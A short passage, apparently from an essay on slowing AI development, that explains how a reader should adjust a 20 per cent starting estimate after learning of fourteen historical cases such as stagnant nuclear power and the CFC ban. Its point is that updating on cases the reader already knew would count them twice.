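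The starting estimate of 20 per cent probably already reflects some of these cases, since most people who have thought about slowing AI know that nuclear power stagnated and that governments banned CFCs. They should update only on the cases that are new to them, because otherwise they would count the familiar ones twice. For a reader who already knew most of the fourteen cases, even the rise from 20 to 22 per cent may be too large.
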